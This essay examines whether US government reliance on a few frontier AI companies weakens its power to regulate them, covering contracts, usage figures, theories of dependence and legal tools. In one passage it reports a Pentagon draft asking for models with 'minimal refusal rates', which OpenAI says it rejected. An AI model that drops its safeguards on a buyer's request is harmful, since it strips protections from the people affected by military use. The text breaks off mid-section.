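# Whether Government Dependence on a Few AI Firms Weakens Its Ability to Regulate Them

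## How governments came to rely on a few AI firms

Governments now use AI models from a handful of companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for military, intelligence and civilian work. The same governments may at some point have to impose safety rules on those companies, meaning binding duties to test, disclose, secure, delay or withhold models because of the harm the models could do. People have long asked whether a state that depends on arms makers or banks becomes less able to regulate them. The same question now applies to AI companies, and most of the relevant facts date from after July 2025.

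Most of them also come from the United States, where all four companies are based, though governments elsewhere largely buy from the same firms. The published numbers come mainly from officials who promote the programs and companies that sell the products, so they need careful reading.

### Why few firms make frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same model can draft a letter, write software and sort intelligence reports. Training one requires scarce researchers and many thousands of specialized chips, which process vast amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. Very few firms can afford this, and they have to keep spending because a leading model may fall behind within months.

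The Pentagon had its own AI models before commercial ones took over. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recalled "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and other places, at a time when roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). Going back would be hard, partly because of the computing power required. Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers, and that secure computing is very expensive (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a set of data centers that the government would own and contractors would run. These would give the Pentagon secure machines for running and adapting models, but it would still lack a frontier model of its own.

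### How agencies reach the models

An agency can get access to an AI model by signing a contract with the developer, buying access through a cloud provider or reseller, or using another company's product that contains the model. The best-known such product is the Maven Smart System, military software from the data company Palantir that merges intelligence and other data for commanders. An agency that uses a model this way may have no contract with the model's developer, and may depend on two or three companies for a single task.

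The legal form of the purchase also affects who sets the terms. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explains the differences in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the contract starts from the seller's standard terms, including its limits on use. When the AI comes as an upgrade to existing office software, changing the AI terms means reopening the whole software deal. Agencies that order from the government's central price list get the terms the central buyer negotiated. A fully negotiated contract gives the government the most room to write its own conditions, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for fast-moving technology. The Pentagon's first frontier AI agreements were "other transactions", which are exempt from the standard federal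 purchasing rules and contain whatever terms the two sides agree on.

### What the Pentagon has bought

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The combined $800 million is a spending limit, and actual payments may be lower. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025).

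*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, September 2026) added detail from more than 400 pages of contract records that the news site sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI and to brief officials on how their models perform. In turn, they could receive briefings on military missions and on the department's plans for future AI adoption. They also agreed to run "risk forecasting" exercises about the dangers of future models, including their own. An amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The government redacted its descriptions of later additions to the contracts, so their full scope is still unknown. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, which is a reason to give more weight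 to the contract language it quotes than to its commentary.

On May 1, 2026, after falling out with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its model Claude, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) names them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which merged with xAI earlier in the year and supplies its Grok models. For frontier models, the choice among the seven is limited to Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are mainly cloud providers here, Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, and Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

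The same three companies supply GenAI.mil, the portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI tools. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026. Its growth was fast by any measure:

- one million users within two months, by the account of the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (the administration's name for the Defense Department);
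- 1.5 million in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026);
- 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, on September 22, according to Mazol;
- more than 2 million in a single week, the latest figure, from Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, published on September 24.

The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since Mazol was counting everyone who had ever used the portal. Officials also disagree about how often people use it. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". Three months later, Mazol said about half a million people used it almost daily. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people have built their work around the tool.

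### The near-free civilian offers

For civilian agencies the main buyer is the General Services Administration, or GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency. In August 2025 it arranged for agencies to have ChatGPT for $1 each, as GSA (2025) announced, and within a week it had secured Claude for all three branches of government at the same price, according to GSA (2025). Grok followed in September at $0.42, a price that Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) set beside OpenAI's dollar. These prices were promotional. Two of the suppliers have since moved to charging by use, with discounts, as the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* shows. (An order by President Donald Trump in September 2026 requires agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI.)

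| Product | First offer | Terms listed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage prices until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage prices until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Agencies took up the offers quickly. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure covers everyone entitled to log in, including those who don't use the tools. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users across federal, state and local government. Anthropic says in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that its customers include about 500 government organizations and that use in federal civilian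 agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. It gives no starting figure, so it is unclear how much those agencies now use its tools.

GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, which gives agencies shared access to commercial models but does not replace them. It was free until September 2026, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage.

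### Core functions and office convenience

A government's dependence on a supplier is how much it would lose, and for how long, if the supplier's service stopped. Contract ceilings and user counts don't measure this. A government may depend more on a tool that a few thousand people use to plan military strikes than on one that two million use to edit memos.

Maven is the clearest case of the government relying on AI firms for a core function. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, which Mazol tied to the war with Iran. On October 1, the Marine Corps widened its Maven licenses across the service, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said at the same conference as Mazol that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.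 The contract ceiling is above $1 billion, five times that of each frontier AI award. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If those systems are no longer running, commanders would have little to fall back on if Maven stopped. Palantir is the direct supplier, but frontier models run inside the software. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

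GenAI.mil is closer to an office convenience. The Pentagon introduced it for back-office work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described its limits by saying that 20 minutes at home with a privately paid Claude account accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. A second official, though, refuses to look at any staff product that has not been through AI at least once. Habits like that can leave an office dependent on a tool it adopted for convenience. Mazol has also said that frontier models will spread to the secret and top-secret networks, where the work is less likely to be clerical.

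Dependence on one company also differs from dependence on the group. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and the department has since brought in several. It would now lose less if any one supplier left. Having several suppliers helps much less if something affects all of them at once, as would a safety rule that delayed or withheld every frontier model above some level of capability.

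### Three meanings of "ability to regulate"

Bargaining power is a government's ability to get something from a particular firm by negotiating, such as a lower price, wider rights of use, or access for inspectors. It depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side can fall back on if they reach no agreement. An agency that can switch between three similar chatbots has more bargaining power than a command that has rebuilt its targeting around one product. The information clauses in the 2025 agreements also affect bargaining power, because a supplier that has seen the department's plans for AI adoption has a good idea of how badly the department needs that supplier.

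A government can also use its bargaining power against safety. One document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this language in a draft and that the company rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon wanted weaker safeguards, so more bargaining power for the government would not have made the models safer.

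Independence of judgment is officials' ability to form their own view of a company's products and their dangers. The contracts' "risk forecasting" clauses are directly relevant to this ability. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The contracts' stated rationale is that frontier developers have the best view of what is coming. These points can both be true. Developers know things about unreleased models that nobody outside can know, so a government needs some way to check what they report.

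Whether to impose safety rules is a political choice. Officials who have every advantage in a negotiation and understand the risks well may still decide against a rule because it would slow down a supplier they need. They may also decide against it for reasons unrelated to purchasing, such as a general dislike of regulation or fear of falling behind China. The absence of a rule is therefore weak evidence of dependence unless other evidence links the two.

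### Buyers and regulators

The agency that buys AI is often not the body that regulates it. GSA negotiates prices, and the CDAO, which became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026, has described its mission as speeding up the military's adoption of AI. Both can write conditions into their own contracts, but neither can tell a company how to test a model that it sells to the public. That requires legislation from Congress or a state, or a regulator acting under such legislation. Similarly, the president's change of vocabulary does not alter existing AI regulations unless Congress legislates, as Vincent pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

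The Pentagon could depend heavily on a supplier while the people who write safety rules hardly depend on it at all. The Pentagon's dependence can weaken those rules only if it influences the people who make them. That influence could come through the president, since both the buying agencies and most federal enforcers answer to the White House, or through the Pentagon's own advice. In September 2026, along with the new user figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

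## The case that dependence weakens regulation

Some people expect a government to go easy on companies whose products it needs. Some of them think a company might threaten to withdraw its service. Others think officials will hold back without any threat, because a rule that slows the company down would also slow the government's own work.

### What its supporters argue

*The National Security Case for Public AI* is the fullest statement of the case, published in 2024, before the Pentagon signed its frontier AI contracts. In it, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue that depending on a few companies is itself a danger. They are responding to the increasingly common argument that the United States needs its leading AI companies to beat China, so anything that restrains them helps China. They warn that the sole supplier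 of something the government needs can demand concessions, charge more, and operate in its private markets "with relative impunity." It can also withhold the product because its leaders disagree with the government's policy. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. Musk's company SpaceX now also supplies the Pentagon with Grok.

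Sitaraman and Pascal make their claim about regulation with the phrase "relative impunity," but they give no example of a regulator sparing a supplier because the government depended on it. Their own example of AT&T suggests the opposite, since the government closely regulated the company's rates and service even though the whole country relied on its telephone monopoly. They propose AI systems that the government builds and runs itself, and rules on market structure, such as a ban on cloud providers' favoring some customers over others. They say much less about duties to test or withhold models.

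Two years later, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited ability to control or oversee the models and data that guide its operations. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They accept that buying commercial technology can save money, but they want the government to rebuild enough in-house expertise to understand and supervise what it buys. Their main concern is control over how the military uses AI, and a government could lose some of that control while keeping its full power to pass safety rules for everyone else.

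Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* starts its argument with Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 not to widely release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. No regulator had the authority to require that decision, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. According to the article, a government that refuses to regulate the leading labs "does not stop needing them" and "remains at their mercy."

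Here the causation is reversed, because the refusal to regulate comes first and leaves the government exposed. The reasons given for the refusal are competition with China, partisanship and a dispute over whether federal law should override state law, not dependence on suppliers. Still, a government could get stuck if a lack of rules lets dependence grow and dependence makes rules harder to pass. Older work in sociology, economics and political science offers several explanations for why needing a company would make it harder to regulate.

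### Power as the reverse of dependence

The most general answer comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a feature of a relationship, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he proposed that it equals B's dependence on A:

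Pab = Dba

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants the things A can provide, and shrinks as those things become easier to get elsewhere. In one of Emerson's examples, a home builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on a lender if no one else will lend.

On this definition, a company may have power that it has never used. Emerson thought power becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. A supplier that has never asked the government for lighter regulation might therefore get it by asking, so the lack of past requests is weak evidence about whether it has power.

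Emerson also argued that power arising from dependence in one matter can be used in another. If one person depends on another for love and respect, he wrote, the other might draw that person into crime. The argument about AI suppliers needs this step. If Emerson was right, a company could use the Pentagon's need for its model to win relief from a testing rule unrelated to the Pentagon's contract. His theory allows for such a trade, but evidence is needed to show whether companies attempt it and whether officials agree.

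Emerson expected the weaker side to adapt as well. Meeting a powerful party's demands is painful when they conflict with one's values, and changing those values can ease the pain. He called this "cost reduction." An official who has repeatedly given up on safety rules may come to believe that the rules were never worth much. That official would feel no pressure and could honestly deny any, but would be just as exposed to the next demand because the dependence would not have changed.

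Emerson listed four changes that would restore the balance. For a government and its AI supplier, they would look roughly like this:

- the government wants less from the supplier, for example by keeping AI out of essential tasks;
- the government finds other sources, such as a second supplier;
- the supplier comes to want more from the government, such as larger contracts or official approval;
- the supplier loses its other sources of what the government provides, for example because several governments agree to buy on the same terms.

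The last two work because dependence usually runs both ways. Emerson wrote a second equation, Pba = Dab, which says that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. When the two sides depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. So showing that AI companies also need the government would not show that the government is free to act.

### Hold-up after the contract begins

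Emerson's account describes a relationship at one moment. The Nobel-winning economist Oliver Williamson explained why a buyer's position can get worse over time. Before signing a contract, a buyer may have several bidders to choose from. Afterwards, the buyer spends money and effort on things that are useful only with the chosen supplier. Williamson called this change, from open competition to a relationship that is expensive to leave, the "fundamental transformation." If switching would cost an agency $10 million, the supplier can raise its price by nearly that much and the agency would still lose money by switching. Economists call this use of a customer's sunk investment "hold-up."

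An agency that adopts a frontier model makes several such investments. Staff learn what the model does well, engineers write instructions and tests around its behavior, and security officials approve it for sensitive networks. Industry participants cited by PYMNTS, a trade publication, say approval for classified networks took 18 months or more before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and now takes less than three months. Faster approval makes switching easier, but the agency would still have to retrain staff and rebuild the software designed around the old model.

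The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counts at least $75 billion that the Defense Department has allocated to AI-driven programs since 2016. Most of that went to things other than language models, and the risk of hold-up applies only to the part that would lose its value if one particular supplier left. Nobody has published a figure for that part. The near-free offers to civilian agencies fit the early stage of a hold-up, in which the supplier makes it easy to start, but ordinary software companies also win customers this way.

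Sitaraman and Pascal think defense contracting shows what happens when the government depends on a few firms. They write that for decades the government has kept making deals with the same firms even when projects ran late, went over budget and produced systems that didn't work, because it had few competitors to turn to and had already spent so much money.

That evidence concerns prices and performance, so it applies less directly to safety rules. A supplier keeps all of the gain from raising its price, but if it uses its leverage to block an industry-wide rule, it shares the gain with every competitor while bearing the consequences of the confrontation alone. Hold-up therefore seems more likely to appear in contract terms, or in pleas for leniency toward one company, than in the defeat of a general safety law. The exception would be a rule that falls mainly on the company with the most advanced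 model.

### Officials who fear harming business

A company can also influence policy without a government contract. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued this in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Officials in a market economy answer to voters for jobs and growth, but private businesses make most of the decisions that produce them. Officials therefore have to keep businesses willing to invest. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same relationship between Elon Musk and the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a large factory.

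Lindblom returned to the idea in a 1982 article. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes his argument that many reforms automatically bring their own punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. For example, if a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers might cut jobs in response to higher costs, even if none of them had lobbied or threatened anyone. Officials can foresee this, so they may never propose the reform, which gives employers a form of influence called structural power.

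Frontier AI companies have some structural power in Lindblom's sense. They are building data centers, supporting stock prices and, in the eyes of many officials, keeping the country ahead of China. An official might drop a safety rule for any of these reasons, even if the government had never bought an AI subscription. Structural power is therefore a rival explanation for weak regulation as much as a part of this case. To show that buying AI makes a difference, one would need evidence that the government's position as a customer weakened regulation further.

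*Business and Bureaucracy* (McNaugher, 1980), a critique written at the RAND Corporation, explains that Lindblom thought the defense industry offered a way around what he called the "business veto." Lindblom argued that defense firms accept tight government control in return for assured profits. If so, large government contracts might make companies easier to regulate.

McNaugher agreed that the Pentagon could control its contractors, but he gave a different reason. Many contractors had spent years building sophisticated weapons to the military's specifications and had no other buyers. The Pentagon also kept large staffs of engineers and cost analysts who could follow what the firms were doing. McNaugher expected that companies with other customers would demand a much higher price for the same obedience, and that some would leave. Frontier AI companies are closer to this second group because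 they sell mainly to businesses and consumers. Federal contracts alone would therefore probably not give the government the kind of control Lindblom had in mind.

### Governing through a supplier's systems

The mechanism that best fits military AI comes from a study of European banking. *Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance* (Braun, 2020) examines why the European Central Bank (ECB) defended a market that other European officials blamed for financial instability.

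After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission proposed a tax on financial transactions, and its 2013 draft would have taxed repos at 0.1%. A repo is a short-term loan in which a bank that needs cash sells securities and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. Lobbyists complained that the Commission had shut them out while writing the draft. The European Central Bank (ECB) objected to the tax, and its officials warned that it could interfere with monetary policy. The ECB steers interest rates through its own repos with banks, and it relies on trading between banks to spread the money through the rest of the system. By the end of 2016, the ten countries still pursuing the tax had agreed to exempt repos.

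Braun argues that the two institutions had compatible goals but used different tools. The Commission governs by writing rules, so it could tax the repo market without weakening its own ability to govern, whereas the ECB governs by trading in that market. Banks gained influence over the ECB because it relied on their market to carry out its policies. Braun calls this infrastructural power. He told The Syllabus that he had "reversed the causal direction" of the term, which originally described a state's ability to carry out its policies throughout society, through systems such as post and transport.

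Braun classes it as a special form of structural power. In his account, officials worry that a rule will make the tools they use to do their jobs less effective, whereas Lindblom's officials worry that it will hurt the economy.

Commanders who plan strikes with Maven are in a similar position to the ECB. The Brennan Center reports that the military has also used Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios. If a safety rule kept a better model off the market, the military would have to keep using a weaker one, whether or not the company complained.

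Braun's theory also makes a different prediction from Lindblom's. If officials fear for the economy, as in Lindblom's theory, all parts of the government should be roughly equally reluctant to regulate. Braun's theory, in which officials fear for their own tools, predicts that agencies that work through frontier models should resist a delay in releasing them more than other agencies do. Braun expected central banks to be less protective of derivatives, for example, because they don't need derivatives markets to carry out monetary policy. By the same logic, the Pentagon should object more to a delay in releasing frontier models than to limits on chatbots sold to teenagers as companions.

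The cases differ. The ECB is independent of elected governments and could take its objections directly to the Commission and to finance ministers. Some of those ministers had their own reason to listen, because a repo tax might have raised the cost of government borrowing. A military command has no comparable independence, and the president can overrule it.

### Threats and unprompted restraint

Self-restraint by officials is easy to allege but hard to prove, because its only result may be a proposal that nobody writes. An open threat leaves evidence, because someone has to make it and someone else has to receive it.

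The repo tax is a useful case because Braun could check the order of events. Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, spoke against a transaction tax before the Commission published its first proposal in 2011. In 2013 the ECB briefed groups of market professionals on the draft before the financial industry began its main campaign that spring. Banks did lobby, and one of their associations commissioned a consultants' report that warned of damage to monetary policy. But by then they were, in a phrase Braun borrows, "pushing against an open door." Braun admits that definite proof is hard to find. Trichet may simply have thought the tax was bad economics, in which case he would have opposed it even if the ECB had used other tools.

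AI suppliers have withheld service from the military before. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over the contract, which shows that the government can sometimes replace a supplier quickly. Musk's refusal over Ukraine was more serious because it affected a military operation. Both cases show that companies can withdraw, but neither was a response to a safety rule, so they do not show that companies use withdrawal to fight regulation.

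Companies can press their case without making threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, who says leading AI companies are "framing too much regulation as a national security liability." The companies are encouraging officials to think about what the government would lose. An official who already relies on their models is likely to accept that argument more readily, and may reach the same conclusion without being lobbied.

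*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes a version of this at the level of whole countries, in which governments may give AI companies favorable rules or loopholes to speed up development relative to rival states. The paper adds that a company's help may strengthen a government at first and leave it dependent later. Its examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure how much power either side gained, and Singh and Reuel concede that companies' intentions are hard to establish. The motive behind the Pentagon AI chief's warning against "unilateral disarmament" is also hard to establish. The warning may reflect the department's reliance on AI companies or a fear of China that any defense official would have.

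### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic helps to separate the two mechanisms. Suppose one official decides whether to impose a safety rule, and does so only if the benefit is greater than the cost to the government:

B > C + p × L × T

B is the rule's benefit to the public. C is what the government loses as a customer because the rule delays new models, and p is the probability that the supplier responds to the rule by withdrawing its service. L is the government's loss for each month without the service, and T is the number of months it takes to find and install a replacement. The units are arbitrary and the numbers below are invented, so only the comparisons are meaningful. In every row, B is 100, p is 0.5 and L is 20.

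| Situation | C | T | p × L × T | Total cost | Does the official act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to replace the supplier | 0 | 6 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Twelve months to replace the supplier | 0 | 12 | 120 | 120 | No |
| Six months, and the rule delays the government's own new models | 50 | 6 | 60 | 110 | No |
| The same delay, with a second supplier ready | 50 | 1 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| A costlier delay, with a second supplier ready | 110 | 1 | 10 | 120 | No |

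The first two rows cover the case where the supplier makes threats. The rule is equally good in both rows and the supplier is equally likely to leave, but the official gives up the rule in the second because replacing the supplier takes twice as long. The official keeps the rule if replacement takes less than ten months and gives it up if it takes longer. If approval were the only obstacle to replacement, the reported change in approval times for classified networks would be enough to reverse the decision in this example, since a T of 18 gives a cost of 180 and a T of 3 gives a cost of 30.

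In the third row, the government can replace the supplier in six months, as in the first row, but the official now drops the rule. Of the total cost of 110, 50 is unrelated to any threat and would remain even if the supplier welcomed the rule and promised to keep serving the government. In the fourth row, a second supplier cuts T to one month, which shrinks the threat enough for the official to keep the rule, but C stays at 50.

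In the last row, C alone is 110 and B is 100, so C would exceed B even if the threat were removed entirely. Adding suppliers cannot change this, because an industry-wide rule delays all of them. If the rule delayed only one company's model, the government could buy a competitor's new model, and C would fall too. Competition between suppliers therefore does more to protect enforcement against a single company than to protect a general safety law.

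### The government's share of the cost

A rule on frontier models can burden the government, as it would any large customer, because the models are general-purpose. Companies base what they sell to the military on the same models they sell to the public, so a rule that delays the public version may also delay the military's. Aviation is different, since a safety rule for airliners doesn't delay fighter jets.

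The size of C depends on the rule. Most proposals to test or delay new models would leave existing ones in use, so the government would lose only the improvement it expected from the next model, and only until the delay ended. That loss would be close to nothing for an office that uses AI to edit memos, but it could be large for a military command that believes an adversary is about to field something better. A rule that forced companies to withdraw a model already in use would make C larger, because agencies would have to go back to an older model or do without one.

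C can also be negative. Testing might reveal that a model has a security flaw or tends to ignore instructions, and a military customer has more reason than most to want to know this before relying on it. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elizabeth Kelly, then head of the US AI Safety Institute, as saying that safety leads to trust and trust leads to adoption. An official who agreed with Kelly might count some safety rules as a gain for the government's own systems. The argument that the government loses as a customer is therefore strongest for rules that delay or withhold models, and much weaker for rules on disclosure and security.

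The government could lower C by exempting itself. A rule might forbid public release of a model but let the military use it. But this would leave some of the most dangerous uses uncovered. It also wouldn't work for a rule that limited the training of new models, since there would be no finished model for the military to use.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that one person weighs all the benefits and costs, but the agencies that buy AI rarely write the safety rules. Legislators who don't use the models might ignore C, or they might give it too much weight if the Pentagon told them about its losses and nobody argued as forcefully for the people the rule would protect.

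It also assumes that the official knows the numbers. B is the value of preventing harms that may never have happened before, and much of the information about those harms comes from the companies themselves. The damage to the military is easier to picture, especially during a war, so an official could weigh both sides honestly and still lean toward inaction.

The monthly loss, L, would be higher in wartime and would rise as agencies shut down the older systems that AI had replaced. It might fall during an outage as people found other ways to do the work. Multiplying a loss by its probability also understates the concern of a cautious commander, who may worry more about losing the service during an operation than about the average loss.

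The model also leaves out the effects of earlier decisions. An official who drops one rule because of a threat shows the company that threats work, which could raise p the next time. If officials also adjust their values in the way Emerson described, B will fall as they persuade themselves that the rule was unnecessary. Under the formula, their decision would then look like a free choice to reject a rule with few benefits, even though dependence had lowered their estimate of those benefits.

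The model's largest omission is the company's side of the decision. It treats p as fixed, but a company that stops serving the government loses revenue and may face retaliation. If officials can make withdrawal damaging enough to the company, p falls toward zero. With p at zero, the official in the third row would impose the rule, because the remaining cost would be only 50, but the rule would still fail in the last row.

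## The case that government keeps the upper hand

Many lawyers doubt that an AI company could stop serving the government whenever it liked, because the government can order it to keep delivering, restrict its exports or buy from a competitor. If they are right, officials have less reason to fear the company. Others argue that buying AI adds to the government's influence because it can set conditions in each contract. Both groups can accept that agencies rely heavily on frontier models, but they think the companies rely on the government at least as much.

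### What the government can order

The broadest power comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act lets the government do several things of very different severity:

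- It can put its own order ahead of every other customer's. For an AI company, that means priority access to the same model everyone else uses. Agencies do this routinely, including for software.
- It can make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since, so courts have said little about its limits.
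- It can demand information. President Joe Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that Trump later rescinded.

The main legal doubt is whether the government can demand a product the company doesn't already make. Federal rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, government lawyers could argue that the product was unchanged, and Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favors them. If it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safety behavior, courts would be more likely to see a new product. Anthropic could also argue that the order forced it to express values it rejects.

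An order to keep supplying a model that the military already uses would probably be easier to defend. Officials would want such an order if a supplier threatened to leave over a safety rule, and they seem to have considered something like it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The government could keep the current model this way, but it could hardly make the company's best engineers put their effort into the next one.

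The Defense Production Act also has political limits, because Congress has to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says the last extension ran to September 30, 2026. Trump was still invoking the act in late October, for oil, Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026). Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched it into a general tool of economic intervention. But after Hegseth's threat, two Democratic senators warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

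The government can act faster through export controls. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad, and it can impose that requirement on a single company by letter, without a public rulemaking. Giving a foreign citizen in the United States access to the technology can also count as an export. A company that serves millions of people online may struggle to separate the users it may still serve from those it may not, so an export order can amount to a shutdown. Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after such an order in June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

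The government can also exclude a company from government business. It can stop buying from the company without any special finding. A supply chain risk designation goes further and bars contractors from using the company's product in their government work. Congress wrote the two main exclusion laws with foreign sabotage in mind. Before 2026, agencies had used the newer law only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under both laws. A district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

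Licensing and antitrust law are weaker tools for now. A nuclear plant needs a license before it can operate, but Congress has created no general license for training or releasing a frontier model. Antitrust law lets the government block mergers, stop unfair conduct and ask a court to break up a company, but it works slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. A year later the judge refused to order the sale of Chrome. The case still shows that the government can take a major supplier to court, although it began long before the Pentagon gave its staff Google's Gemini.

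### What companies need from the government

Frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and governments control much of what goes into it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, so tariffs and trade policy affect their price and supply. Data centers need environmental permits and connections to the power grid. Companies also need legal protection, or at least predictable law. Courts and legislators will decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal, who pays when a model causes harm, and whether federal law overrides stricter state rules.

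An official could in principle trade any of these for safety commitments, but different bodies control them. A county may decide on a data center's permit, and a judge in a copyright case does not bargain on behalf of the Pentagon. Withholding help would also slow construction that the government wants its companies to finish quickly. If officials believe the country needs the data centers to compete with China, a threat to block them isn't very credible.

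Some forms of support could even make the government more reluctant to regulate. Kalash (2026), a fellow at a Canadian think tank, reports in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Kalash sees some benefits in public ownership but warns that a government may be less willing to investigate an AI company it partly owns. The government would then be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. A stake would give it more say over the company but also a financial reason to protect the company's profits.

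Companies treat the government as a danger to their business. Anthropic warned investors about the president's order to stop using its models, the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions. Such warnings are normally weak evidence, because companies face lawsuits for leaving out a risk and rarely for including too many, but all three of these events had already happened.

### How much revenue comes from government

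Government customers provide only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Drawing on the company's October IPO filing, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion.

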